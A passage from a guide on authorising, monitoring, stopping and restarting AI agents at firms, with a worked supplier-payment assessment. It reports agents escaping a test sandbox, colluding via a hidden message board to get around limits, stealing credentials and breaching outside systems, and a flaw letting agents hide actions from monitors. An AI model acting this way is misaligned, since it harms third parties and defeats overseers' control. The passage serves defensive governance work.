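The list of changes should come from several sources, including the supplier's release notes, the history of the agent's instructions, access logs, daily volumes and past incidents. The bank's change requests aren't enough, because they leave out changes that nobody reported.

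Suppose the bank finds 200 changes:

| | Material | Trivial | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| The triggers caught it | 9 | 24 | 33 |
| The triggers missed it | 3 | 164 | 167 |
| Total | 12 | 188 | 200 |

The triggers missed 3 of the 12 material changes (25%) and flagged 24 of the 188 trivial ones (about 13%). With only 12 material changes, the 95% Wilson interval for the miss rate runs from about 9% to 53%, so the team should pay more attention to which changes the triggers missed than to the exact rate. If all three were changes of purpose, the bank probably has no trigger for them.

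After adding a new trigger, the bank should repeat the test with changes from another period or department, because it wrote the trigger to catch the original 200. Shajari similarly proposes comparing authorisation methods by how often they miss kinds of change that other people chose and the developers haven't seen.

The replay tests only the design of the triggers. To test whether they work in practice, the assessor looks for a dated reauthorisation after each of the nine material changes that the triggers caught. If she finds six, only half of the year's 12 material changes led to a reauthorisation.

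### Triggers that are too sensitive or too loose

Triggers that are too loose let the bank keep using a system that nobody has properly approved, while triggers that are too sensitive waste staff time. If each review takes two days of staff time, the 33 reviews in the replay would take 66 days. Suppose stricter triggers would have caught 11 of the 12 material changes but caused 90 reviews, which would take 180 days. That is 114 more days to catch two more material changes, or 57 days for each. This may be too much for an agent that closes dormant accounts holding up to £100, but it could be worthwhile for one that can freeze a large employer's payroll.

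If the bank adopts the stricter triggers without adding staff, each review will get little more than a third of the time it needs. Reviewers may then approve changes without reading them, like the clerks who had too many closures to check.

A quick first check can reduce the time spent on reviews. If a qualified person spends half an hour on each of the 90 changes, the first checks take 45 hours, or about six working days. If 15 of the changes then need a full review, the total is about 36 days, less time than the bank spends now. But the person doing the first check could wrongly dismiss a material change, so this step needs its own seeded-error test.

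Overly burdensome reauthorisation can also discourage people from reporting changes. OWASP's *NIST SP 800 37r1 FPD Appendix F* (2009), a page of public comments on an earlier draft of SP 800-37, includes one from Walter Houser. He wrote that many people had come to treat no change as significant, largely to avoid reauthorisation, and that agencies might delay valuable upgrades for the same reason. He wanted reauthorisation only after a fundamental change to a system's architecture, mission or technology. This is one person's view, and he gave no figures to support it. His proposed rule would also miss many changes that matter for AI, such as a new line in an agent's instructions.

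FedRAMP has since moved closer to Houser's position. Until this year, cloud providers had to ask the government for permission before making significant changes to their services. FedRAMP's *Delivering Significant Change* (2026) called this requirement historically one of the largest incentives for providers to build separate versions for government. The new rules require no more than notice for most changes. That makes sense for a provider with good security and frequent updates, but its customers have to read the notices and decide whether their own authorisations still hold.

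Outsiders may also exploit a sensitive trigger. Shajari warns that an attacker could deliberately produce alarming evidence so that the software keeps reducing an agent's authority. For example, if the bank suspends automatic freezes whenever transactions look unusual, criminals could make unusual transactions to keep their own accounts open. The bank could send the affected cases to a person while the agent continues with the others.

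An assessor can look for signs that staff are avoiding the triggers, such as splitting one large change into several small ones, describing a new model as a routine update, or using the emergency procedure every month. If a review is required at 400 recommendations a day and the volume has stayed at 399 for weeks, the assessor should ask what happened to the other cases.

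## Who can stop a system and who can restart it

If the bank's dormant-account agent starts closing accounts that customers still use, someone has to stop it immediately, without waiting for a review of its authorisation. The bank's incident plan should name who can stop the agent and who decides when it may restart.

### Five powers in an incident

An incident plan should assign five powers separately:

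| Power | At the bank | Possible holder | If nobody holds it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declare an incident | Treat several complaints about closed accounts as one problem | The duty manager, after a report from any employee | Each complaint goes to a different clerk |
| Suspend the system | Stop the agent from choosing more accounts to close | Any team leader, or the engineer on call | Staff watch the agent continue while they look for a manager |
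| Cancel queued actions | Remove closures that are waiting for the night program | The duty manager | The agent stops, but accounts still close overnight |
| Notify those affected | Tell customers, and regulators where necessary | The compliance officer on duty | Customers find out when a payment fails |
| Permit restart | Issue a new authorisation | The risk committee | An engineer turns the agent back on when work piles up |

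In a small firm, one person may hold several of these powers, but each power needs a deputy for nights and holidays. Suspension may also require revoking the agent's credentials. Cancelling queued actions takes judgement, because abandoning a half-finished action can make things worse. If the bank has closed an account but not yet returned the customer's money, it should still return the money.

### Why stopping should need less authority

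Let *p* be the chance that a system is faulty, *h* the harm it does per hour if it is, and *c* the hourly cost of stopping it. Stopping is worthwhile when the expected harm is greater than the cost:

*p* × *h* > *c*, so *p* > *c* / *h*

Suppose a bank's AI agent would do £10,000 of harm an hour if it were faulty, and pausing it costs £500 an hour. The bank should then pause the agent if the chance of a fault is above 5%. A team leader who sees three odd complaints in a morning may put the chance at 10%, which is enough to justify a pause.

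By the same rule, the bank should restart the agent only when the chance of a fault is below 5%. Showing this usually requires finding the cause, fixing it and testing the repair. A team leader can reasonably suspect a fault within minutes, but she is unlikely to have the evidence needed for a restart, and she may be under pressure to clear the backlog. Restarting the agent should therefore require approval from someone who has seen the evidence and has the authority to accept the remaining risk.

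The main objection is that stopping an essential service also causes harm. If the agent pays wages and a pause costs £9,000 an hour, the threshold rises to 90%. If stopping costs more than the fault, a complete stop is never worthwhile. The formula is also crude, since harm rarely grows at a steady rate and some of it is permanent.

A bank can reduce the disruption from stopping an AI system by preparing a fallback. The FCA expects firms to maintain fallback options for their AI systems, according to The Paypers (2026). For example, clerks could pay wages from a saved list, or the agent could stop closing accounts but continue to freeze suspicious ones. The bank could also require a manager to confirm a team leader's stop within an hour. If the manager doesn't respond, the system should stay off, because otherwise silence would count as permission to restart.

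### The Hugging Face incident as a test of process

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Most were running on a research model that OpenAI did not plan to release, and they were taking a cybersecurity test called ExploitGym in an environment meant to isolate them. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) shows what staff saw and how they responded:

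| Date | What people saw | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Around 26 May | An internal team saw an agent using an unapproved message board, and cases of forbidden internet access | The activity continued into June |
| 27 June | A security tool raised an alert, and responders traced it to ExploitGym | On-call staff advised that they did not need to stop the test |
| 5 July | After an outage, responders found that an intruder had administrator control of an internal software service | OpenAI took the service offline, revoked the agents' credentials and made repairs |
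| 7 July | Leaders of incident response did not yet understand the importance of the message board | OpenAI restarted its cybersecurity tests |
| 11–13 July | Hugging Face detected an intrusion | Hugging Face locked the agents out |
| 16–17 July | Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion publicly | OpenAI contacted it as a customer, to ask about its own data |
| 19 July | OpenAI's security tool raised another alert | Responders traced it to ExploitGym and began stopping the test |
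| 20 July | OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored | OpenAI told Hugging Face that its agents were probably involved |

OpenAI had signs of trouble 46, 14 and 6 days before the agents first got into Hugging Face's systems. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that the company missed some warnings and failed to act on others. The alerts may have been harder to interpret at the time because a cybersecurity test asks agents to behave like attackers. OpenAI acknowledged that, in hindsight, some early signals could have led to a faster response.

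The restart on 7 July is an especially useful case for assessors. By 27 June, responders had worked out that agents were using the software service as a message board. But when OpenAI made its repairs a week later, the leaders responsible for incident response did not know about the board or why it mattered. The repairs addressed the weakness that responders had found but left the agents' habit of working together to get around limits. Agents reached the internet again just after midnight on 8 July.

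Neither Hugging Face nor OpenAI identified the source of the attack alone. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) attributed the attack to an autonomous AI agent system but did not name OpenAI. Willison (2026) pointed out in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that OpenAI learned of its role when it asked Hugging Face to revoke the stolen credentials and found that Hugging Face had already done so. OpenAI (2026) publicly disclosed its involvement on 21 July.

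OpenAI suspended the system in stages. It blocked ExploitGym by 20 July, and by 23 July staff reported that they had shut down all work involving that family of research models. OpenAI stopped all training and use of the main model on 25 July, then found and shut down another version from the same family on 29 July. To stop every copy of a system quickly, a firm needs to know where they all are.

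OpenAI also invited outside investigators. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 had joined the attack. Many of the agents stopped at the same moment early on 12 July. The investigators thought an external process had probably stopped them, but could not explain why. A firm shouldn't count this kind of event as a successful control unless it can show who or what caused the stop.

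The investigation leaves OpenAI's own response largely unchecked, because Wijk and colleagues, of the AI safety organisations METR and Redwood Research, had no mandate to assess how OpenAI investigated the incident or planned to prevent another. OpenAI could also redact non-public information, although the investigators said it had removed nothing important beyond what they noted. A commenter on a forum copy of the report objected that these terms fell far short of the access and editorial independence that US transport accident investigators have. METR had previously proposed that outsiders examine whether a developer's planned fixes address the root causes, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

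OpenAI has since set a 30-minute limit for its most serious alerts. If on-call staff can't establish within that time that an alert is false, they should pause the activity. OpenAI is also writing a protocol that will specify who may pause work, notify affected parties and approve a restart. These are sensible changes, and the 30-minute rule puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to continue. OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach, but it made that estimate knowing what to look for.

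### The Medicare case and late notification

On 18 June, an OpenAI agent gained access to non-public data in a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. It was already 19 June in Australia, so the intervals below use Australian dates. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* used documents released to parliament on 23 November to reconstruct what happened after the agent gained access.

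| Interval | Time taken |
|---|---|
| From the agent's access to OpenAI's internal record of it, by 12 August | Up to 54 days |
| From that record to OpenAI's email to the government, on 10 September | At least 29 days |
| From the email to the first time the agency's security staff looked at it | About 36 hours |
| From the email to the prime minister's office and national cybersecurity officials | 9 days |

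The first delay occurred because OpenAI did not detect the breach until it reviewed old records after the Hugging Face incident. The second occurred because OpenAI, once it knew what had happened, waited about a month to tell the government. It then sent the message to an address meant for security tips from the public, so the message still had to be passed on to someone senior.

Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, apologised at a parliamentary hearing on 6 October. He said that OpenAI had wanted to understand the facts before contacting anyone, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. He now thought it was "better to inform even with partial information". He also agreed that the government might never have discovered the breach without OpenAI's email.

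A firm can send a short notice first and corrections later, although an early notice may be wrong or cause needless alarm, which is a reason to wait. The first notice need only give the time of the event, the system affected, what the firm doesn't yet know, and when it will send an update. The firm should also confirm that a person with authority has received the notice.

Kwon's evidence suggests that OpenAI now reports incidents faster. It notified the New South Wales government of another incident within 48 hours, according to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026) reported that the company was reviewing its agents' tests back to November 2025. Anthropic told the inquiry that it had searched hundreds of millions of transcripts and found no similar breaches of Australian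 government websites. The government is considering mandatory reporting of AI-related cybersecurity incidents, which OpenAI said it would welcome.

### Pauses, restarts and the conditions for resuming

OpenAI paused larger parts of its work twice more. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, August 2026) reported that the company had paused frontier training efforts and moved resources into safety. OpenAI restarted its largest planned training run on 28 August, according to *Path to Astra*. Anthropic also halted its external cybersecurity evaluations and paused its riskier reinforcement learning for several weeks, as it reported in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026).

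OpenAI's next pause came in September, after a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. Its decision not to release GPT-6.1 Astra that month was separate. OpenAI resumed training its most advanced models on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began. According to the Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, OpenAI cited security testing, repairs, and better monitoring and shutdown systems as its grounds for resuming. OpenAI had also restricted internet access.

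OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*, published on 23 October, describes how teams of its own AI agents tried to break out of the new environment. They found several weaknesses, including some that let them reach the live internet, and OpenAI made repairs. An outsider could check some of the grounds for resuming more easily than others:

| Ground for resuming | How an outsider could check it |
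|---|---|
| The environment blocks internet access | Try to reach an outside test server from within it |
| OpenAI has repaired the weaknesses | Repeat the attempts that succeeded before the repairs |
| Monitoring and shutdown have improved | Stage forbidden behaviour, then time the alert and the stop |
| Agents had no hidden route to the internet that they could "trivially exploit" | Agree first on what "trivially" means |

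All of these checks require access to OpenAI's systems, and someone outside the company has to carry them out. On 22 October, METR and Redwood reported several vulnerabilities from a pilot review earlier in the year, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had fixed all those affecting its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood had not verified the fixes, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). The review shows why a company's own claim to have fixed a problem is weak evidence by itself, though it doesn't show whether the October restart was premature.

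A firm can make its restart conditions easier to check by writing them before it knows the test results. For the bank's agent, a condition could require it to classify correctly all 60 accounts that it wrongly closed and at least 295 of 300 other accounts chosen by internal audit. Internal audit can run that test without relying on the engineers' opinion of whether the agent is ready.

### Rehearsing the decision

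In a tabletop exercise, staff talk through an imaginary incident while a facilitator gives them information in stages. The evidence should be incomplete, because real evidence usually is. At the bank, the facilitator could proceed as follows:

1. At 10am, the call centre has received three complaints about closed accounts. It normally receives one a day.
2. At 10.20am, an engineer reports that the agent is running normally.
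3. At 10.45am, a clerk remembers a similar complaint last month. The head of retail banking is on a flight.
4. At 11.15am, someone notices that 140 closures are due to take effect tonight.

After each stage, the facilitator asks what the staff would do, who has the authority to do it, and whom they would tell. The staff do well if they suspend the agent before they know the cause and remember to cancel the queue. They do badly if they spend an hour discussing whether the complaints are related. The bank should sometimes use a false alarm so that staff don't learn to stop the agent every time.

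The scenario should also test whether earlier warnings reach decision-makers. In the OpenAI case, people saw important signs in May and June that did not reach the right leaders in July. The facilitator can give a junior employee one warning beforehand and see whether it reaches the person deciding on a restart.

### Running a live stop drill

A tabletop exercise shows whether people know what to do, but not whether the stop button works. To test the button, the team needs a stop drill with running software. The team can fill a test copy of the banking system with fictitious accounts and check that it has the same settings as the live system but no connection to real customers. The team then makes the agent start closing the wrong accounts, and the staff on duty have to notice and stop it.

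The team records four times:

- *t*₀, when the fault begins
- *t*₁, when a person or a monitoring tool detects it
- *t*₂, when the report reaches someone with authority to suspend the agent
- *t*₃, when the last unwanted action takes effect

Time to detection is *t*₁ − *t*₀. The time to reach a person with authority is *t*₂ − *t*₁, and the time from then to effective suspension is *t*₃ − *t*₂. The team should take *t*₃ from the account records rather than the agent's status, which may change to "stopped" while queued closures continue.

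Suppose the agent closes 36 accounts an hour:

| Stage | Clock time | Minutes | Accounts wrongly closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fault to detection | 10.00 to 10.40 | 40 | 24 |
| Detection to a person with authority | 10.40 to 11.25 | 45 | 27 |
| Person with authority to effective suspension | 11.25 to 11.40 | 15 | 9 |
| Total | | 100 | 60 |

The bank could prevent up to 27 of these closures by letting the person who receives the alert suspend the agent, but at most nine by making the stop button faster.

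The number of completed actions matters because a fast agent can do a lot of damage during a short delay. On 19 July, OpenAI's responders began stopping ExploitGym 5 hours and 34 minutes after the first alert of the day. In that time, agents read 956 stored secrets, such as passwords and keys, from OpenAI's own systems.

The drill should include a restart. The assessor can try to restart the agent with a team leader's login, which the software should reject, and then with the correct approval. She should also check whether the agent restarts by itself when an engineer reboots the server. Once staff have practised, the bank can repeat the drill at night without warning, since an arrangement that works during the day may depend on people who have gone home.

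### From an incident to a new authorisation

An incident is evidence that something the organisation believed about its system was wrong. The old authorisation should therefore stay suspended until someone makes a new decision, even if the engineers have changed only one line of code.

Suppose the bank's agent closed the 60 accounts because it mistook seasonal accounts for dormant ones. The risk committee should see the cause, the repair, the results of the new test and any objections. It could then allow a limited restart: for a month, the agent closes no more than 20 accounts a day, and a clerk approves each closure. If the bank has to restart the agent before it knows the cause, the record should name the person who accepted that risk and explain why they accepted it.

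The committee should also ask which event could have warned the bank earlier, and make that event a trigger. For example, the bank might suspend the agent automatically after two complaints in one week about wrongly closed accounts. OpenAI is planning similar triggers for behaviour that suggests an agent is misaligned, meaning it acts against its developer's intentions. This behaviour includes attempts to get around boundaries and unauthorised coordination between agents. Both had happened before the restart on 7 July, so such triggers might have led OpenAI to reconsider the restart. The bank should add its own incident to the changes it uses to test its triggers.

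To test this control, the assessor lists every suspension from the past year and looks for a dated authorisation before each restart. She then compares the cause of each incident with the evidence for restarting. If the agent misjudged seasonal accounts and the test before the restart used only accounts with no activity for ten years, the bank authorised the restart without good reason to think it had solved the problem.

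### Reporting near-misses

A near-miss is an event that could have caused harm but didn't. For example, the bank's agent tries to close a large employer's account, and the £100 limit blocks it. Because the software works, nobody opens an incident or asks why the agent treated a busy payroll account as dormant.

According to The Paypers, the FCA's statement of 19 October 2026 said that it wants firms to report near-misses as well as serious AI failures, and to keep checking that their agents still meet the conditions for using them. The regulator also expects firms to have escalation triggers, and said it would update its guidance as the technology changes.

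A firm still has to decide what "significant" means for its own systems. If the bank reports every blocked action, nobody will read the reports. One workable rule is to report an event if only one control, or luck, prevented serious harm. Under this rule, the bank would report the attempt to close the employer's account if the £100 limit was the only barrier, but not a mistyped account number that three separate checks would have caught.

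Staff may also hide near-misses if reporting one leads to blame or a week of paperwork. The bank can keep the first report to a few lines and thank people for sending it. It should not set a target for reducing the number of reports, because the easiest way for staff to meet it is to stop reporting.

The assessor can test the process using the log of blocked actions. Suppose she picks 30 at random, and an experienced investigator judges that 6 were significant near-misses. If only 2 of the 6 appear in the bank's incident records, she should find out who saw the other 4 and whether they knew a blocked action could be worth reporting.

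## A worked assessment of a supplier-payment agent

This example, including its figures, is invented. A wholesaler pays about 1,500 supplier invoices a month. An AI agent reads the invoices, proposes payments and prepares changes to suppliers' bank details.

Under the company's payment policy, a clerk may approve payments up to £10,000, and a manager approves anything larger. Two people must approve a change of bank details, and one of them must first phone the supplier on a number already on file. The UK's National Crime Agency and NatWest bank recommend this call because fraudsters often pose as suppliers and ask for payment to a new account. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *National Crime Agency and NatWest Issue Joint Warning Over Invoice Fraud Threat*, the 83 victims who reported invoice fraud in September 2025 lost an average of £47,000 each.

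### One payment, from invoice to bank

The assessor picks a payment of £8,640 to a packaging supplier and follows it through the company:

1. On Monday, the supplier emails an invoice with new bank details. The agent matches the invoice to a purchase order, then prepares a payment and a change to the supplier's record.
2. A clerk phones the supplier, confirms the new account and approves the change. A manager also approves it, and the agent's account saves the new details.
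3. On Tuesday, another clerk opens the proposed payment. She sees the supplier, the amount, a tick for the purchase order and one line of explanation, with links to the documents. She approves it.
4. The payment system adds the payment to a queue and sends it to the bank that afternoon.
5. The bank returns a reference number, which the system stores with the clerk's name and the model version.

Everyone followed the policy. But the agent's account saved the new bank details, so the assessor checks whether it could have done so without the two approvals. She logs in to a test copy of the system as the agent and changes a fictitious supplier's details without any approval, and the system accepts the change. The logs show 31 real changes in the past six months, all with two approvals, so the agent did not bypass the approvals in that period.

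The clerk's approval is harder to judge because the log doesn't show whether she opened the documents. COSO, a US group of accounting and auditing bodies that publishes a widely used framework for internal controls, explains why this matters in *Achieving Effective Internal Control Over Generative AI* (2026). Under its guidance on financial reporting, a manager who approves a match using only the AI's output is relying on the AI, so the company needs stronger evidence that the AI works. A reviewer who repeats the match herself is not relying on it in this sense.

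### What the tests found

The team chose 59 payments at random from the company's bank statements and tried to trace each one to the person who approved it. Two had no identifiable approver. Both had gone through an emergency payment screen that staff open with a shared login.

The failure rate in the sample is 2/59, or about 3.4%, but the true rate could be higher. To find a one-sided 95% upper bound, the team looks for the rate *p* at which a sample of 59 would contain two failures or fewer only 5% of the time:

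(1 − *p*)⁵⁹ + 59*p*(1 − *p*)⁵⁸ + 1,711*p*²(1 − *p*)⁵⁷ = 0.05

The answer is about 10.3%, which would be roughly 155 payments a month.

Approvers caught 12 of 20 seeded errors, or 60%, with a 95% range of about 39% to 78%. The company's target was 90%. They caught 10 of the 12 errors on invoices with a purchase order, but only 2 of the 8 on invoices without one, such as a bill for repairs that nobody had requested. *Accounts Payable Fraud in the Age of AI*, a PYMNTS Intelligence survey of 150 US executives produced with the payments company Bottomline, found that only 12% strongly agreed that their approval controls keep up with the speed and volume of payments.

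The company made 12 changes affecting the agent in six months. Five needed a new authorisation, but only three received one. Nobody asked for one when an employee told the agent to clear invoices faster, or when the company added 300 suppliers from a business it had bought.

For the stop drill, the team loaded a test copy of the payment system with 130 approved payments to the wrong accounts and started sending them at 2pm. A monitoring tool alerted the duty clerk at 2.08pm. Only the IT manager may stop the agent, and the message didn't reach him until 2.39pm. He stopped the agent at 2.47pm, but all 130 payments had already gone out. Stopping the agent sooner would not have helped, because the payment system sends approved payments whether or not the agent is running.

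### The completed grid

Some cells cover both payments and bank details, or more than one control. The team gives these cells the lowest grade that applies.

| Process | Who may act? | What evidence reaches them? | Until when does the authorisation hold? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standards | **Designed but unproven.** The policy names the approvers, but 2 of 59 payments had no identifiable one | **Designed but unproven.** The policy lists the documents to check, but approvers missed 8 of 20 errors | **Designed but unproven.** The policy sets an end date, which has not arrived, and its triggers cover all five material changes |
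| Access management | **Absent.** Nothing stops the agent's account from changing bank details alone | **Informal habit.** One depot keeps paper delivery notes, and clerks usually phone to check them | **Designed but unproven.** The agent's login should expire with the authorisation, but nobody has tested this |
| Evaluation | **Out of scope.** Testers do not assign authority | **Works in practice.** Approvers must acknowledge a monthly report of the agent's mistakes, and all six reports matched the raw results | **Informal habit.** An analyst repeats the original tests most months, but no rule requires it |
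| Release | **Works in practice.** The finance director had the right to approve releases and signed all three, and the software rejected an unsigned one | **Works in practice.** The team traced every important claim in the three decisions to the raw results | **Designed but unproven.** Two of the five changes that needed a new authorisation did not get one |
| Incident response | **Absent.** The IT manager may stop the agent, but nobody may stop queued payments | **Designed but unproven.** The alert took 31 minutes to get from the clerk to the IT manager | **Works in practice.** In the drill, the software refused a restart until the finance director approved it |

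### Choosing a response to each gap

A company can respond to a gap by enforcing an existing rule, extending an existing control, adding a control, reducing the agent's authority, or having a named person accept the risk in writing. The table shows the company's choices for its six main gaps.

| Gap | Response | What the company does |
|---|---|---|
| The agent can change bank details alone | Enforce an existing rule | Removes the permission and makes the software require two people |
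| Some payments have no identifiable approver | Extend an existing control | Requires personal logins on the emergency screen |
| Approvers miss too many errors | Reduce the agent's authority | Stops the agent from proposing payments without a purchase order |
| Some changes bypass reauthorisation | Extend an existing control | Makes the release system cover instructions and supplier lists |
| Queued payments continue after a stop | Add a control | Builds a button that holds the queue |
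| Clerks can't see one depot's delivery notes | Accept the risk | The finance director signs for six months |

The policy already requires two people to approve a change of bank details, so the company only has to make the software enforce it. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written with five other cybersecurity agencies, describes what could happen otherwise. In its hypothetical example, a company gives a procurement agent broad access and checks its permissions only at launch. An attacker then takes over one of the agent's minor tools and uses the agent's rights to approve payments. The logs look normal because they show the approvals under a trusted agent's name.

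Both people must also approve the same account number. *Provable Compliance* (2026), a proposed protocol for checking transactions, requires this for payments that need two approvers. If someone edits the account number after the first approval, the company's software should cancel that approval and restart the approval process.

The finance director could accept the bank-detail risk instead, but a single fraud could cost far more than changing a permission. She might also lose insurance cover. Mondaq's *How Artificial Intelligence (AI) Is Reshaping Fraud Risk* notes that a claim may depend on whether the policy required call-backs and separation of duties, and whether staff followed them.

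Personal logins for the emergency screen would let the company identify who approved each payment. Closing the screen would also prevent payments with no identifiable approver, but staff need it when a supplier threatens to stop deliveries. There are only a few emergency payments each month, so the team can check all of them instead of taking a sample.

The approvers' results are harder to improve. If the company added a second approver who also caught 60% of errors, and the two missed errors independently, together they would catch 84%:

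1 − 0.4² = 0.84

They would probably catch fewer, because an error that fools one person is likely to fool another. Even 84% is below the company's target, and every payment would need two reviews. The company instead has staff prepare payments for the roughly 250 invoices a month that have no purchase order, where approvers did worst. At five minutes each, this takes about 21 hours a month.

Approvers caught 10 of the 12 errors (83%) on the remaining invoices, but the sample is small and the 95% confidence interval runs from about 55% to 95%. The company therefore needs a larger seeded-error test. The finance director accepts the risk for these invoices until that test is done.

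The release system requires a signature for a new model but not for edited instructions or new suppliers, so the company extends the requirement to both. It also checks the agent's instructions whenever the payment policy changes, so that the agent doesn't follow outdated rules. *TRACE* (2026) gives an example involving a $45,000 invoice. The payment policy had started to require a procurement review above $25,000, but the agent's instructions still treated anything under $50,000 as routine. The agent skipped the review, even though the supplier's record was marked as needing one.

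The depot's paper delivery notes affect about 15 payments a month, none above £200, so the company could lose at most £3,000 a month. Connecting the depot to the main system would cost £40,000, which would take more than a year to recover even if every one of these payments were wrong. The finance director therefore signs to accept the risk, and the clerks continue their phone calls.

The smaller gaps need less work. The company makes the analyst's repeat tests a written duty, and the team tests the login's expiry by moving the clock forward in a test copy.

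### Why only one gap needs a new control

Most of these repairs extend the company's existing two-person rule, personal logins and release system to parts of the agent's work they had not covered. A new AI framework would mostly repeat those requirements, and someone would still have to change the agent's permissions.

COSO similarly adapts its existing framework to generative AI instead of creating a separate one, and the Australian Signals Directorate recommends managing AI agents within established cybersecurity frameworks. Specialised guidance could also take a long time to arrive. In January, NIST (2026) planned to release its overlay for agents last in a series of five publications and to finalise the whole series in 2027.

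The queue is different because no existing rule or system covers it. Nobody has the authority to hold approved payments, and the software can't hold them. This mattered less when clerks entered about 20 payments at a time and could phone the bank about a mistake, but the agent fills the queue much faster. The gap illustrates the Australian Signals Directorate's warning that controls designed for people don't always work for agents.

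ITWeb's *Beyond the red flags* points out that an alert about an unusual invoice does not automatically stop the payment, so a better alarm would not solve the problem either. The company therefore gives the duty clerk a button that holds every unsent payment the agent prepared. Only the finance director can release them. Wages and taxes continue because they use a separate queue.

If the clerk had pressed this button at 2.08pm in the drill, and the payments had left at an even rate, about 22 would have gone out:

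130 × 8/47 ≈ 22

The new control belongs in the company's existing incident plan.

### The authorisation

After making the repairs and repeating the relevant tests, the company writes a new authorisation:

| Item | Authorisation |
|---|---|
| Purpose | Read supplier invoices, propose payments, and prepare bank-detail changes for two people to approve |
| Limits | Version 3 of the model. Only invoices with a purchase order. The agent may not approve or send payments, or save bank details. Clerks approve up to £10,000 and managers approve larger payments |
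| Evidence relied on | The agent's login failed to change bank details on 20 January. In a second drill, 24 of 130 payments left before the hold. Approvers caught 10 of 12 errors on invoices with a purchase order |
| Decision-maker | Helen Marsh, finance director, 1 February. She accepts the risk from missed errors until a larger test on 31 March, and from the depot's paper notes until expiry |
| Triggers | A new model, instruction or tool, a new group of suppliers, a change in the payment policy, more than 1,800 proposals in a month, or two wrong payments in a month |
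| Expiry | 31 July, when the agent's login also stops working |

This gives more detail about the decision than the sample inventory entry for an invoice-reading tool in COSO's guidance. That entry lists the tool's owner, purpose, data, model, hosting and importance, but not who authorised it or when the authorisation ends.

A manager may approve a £50,000 payment that the agent proposes, but this doesn't give the agent any more authority over the next one. Likewise, in *Provable Authority* (2026), a proposed protocol for recording who may approve what, a person's approval applies to one transaction and leaves the agent's standing limits unchanged.

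The finance director also has to decide whether this work is suitable for an agent. The Australian Signals Directorate recommends using agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks, and a strict reading could rule out supplier payments. The company argues that the agent only makes proposals, which people can reject before any money moves. That argument is weaker while approvers miss errors, so the larger seeded-error test on 31 March is important.

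### Replacing the model

In April, the company wants to replace version 3 with a model from another supplier. This triggers a new authorisation, and the table shows which findings need a fresh test.

| Finding | After the replacement | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's login can't change bank details | Stands, after one fresh attempt | The permission belongs to the login, not the model |
| Two of 59 payments had no identifiable approver | Stands, along with any later checks of the emergency screen | The cause was a shared login |
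| The agent matches invoices correctly | Retest | This depends directly on the model |
| Approvers catch errors at a certain rate | Retest | The seeded errors resembled version 3's mistakes |
| Two of five changes bypassed reauthorisation | Stands | This describes the company's release process |
| The duty clerk can hold the queue | Stands, after one fresh attempt | The button is part of the payment system |
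| The monitoring tool detects faults within eight minutes | Retest | It may not recognise the new model's mistakes |
| The depot's notes put at most £3,000 a month at risk | Stands | The number and size of these payments have not changed |

The choice of model can make a large difference to the results marked "retest". In *DEPUTYBENCH*, Zhao and Lin (2026) tested 12 models as agents in simulated companies, and removed a software barrier so that forbidden actions could succeed. In one task, an agent must decide whether to approve a payment of 86,400 after a notice has lowered the usual limit from 100,000 to 50,000. Across all tasks, the rate at which models avoided forbidden actions ranged from 62.7% to 99.1% of the runs where such actions were possible.

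A cautious model can fail to complete legitimate tasks. The two safest models in the study, GPT 6 Astra and GPT 6.1 Sol, left 15.8% and 11.6% of them incomplete. The company should therefore also measure how often the new model wrongly flags good invoices.

The organisation should also remove the purchase order from some test invoices and check that the agent stops. In a smaller experiment by Zhao and Lin, six models took restricted actions in 3.5% of runs when the records clearly denied permission, and in 10.3% when the evidence was missing. But 61 of the 100 actions taken without evidence came from four privacy tasks. Without those tasks, the difference was 1.8 percentage points and could have been due to chance. The result is a good reason to run this test, but it can't be used to estimate how often a payment agent would fail.

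For the invoice test itself, the company could borrow the scoring method in *AppSci-Bench* (2026), which uses 60 invoices. An agent's score depends 30% on correct decisions, 30% on the share of bad invoices it flags, 20% on identifying the type of fault, and 20% on whether its reasons give a reviewer enough detail to act on. Suppose 10 of the 60 invoices are bad. An agent flags only five of them but does everything else perfectly:

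0.3 × 55/60 + 0.3 × 5/10 + 0.2 + 0.2 = 0.825

It scores 82.5% despite missing half the bad invoices, so the company needs a separate minimum for the share it flags.

The company can then run the old and new models on the same invoices for two weeks, while blocking the new model's proposals from reaching the payment system. COSO describes a similar comparison for a model that monitors expenses, where the person responsible for the control and the reviewers must both sign before the new version goes live. Before the finance director signs the new authorisation, the assessor tries to install the new model. The release system should block the installation because the authorisation is unsigned.
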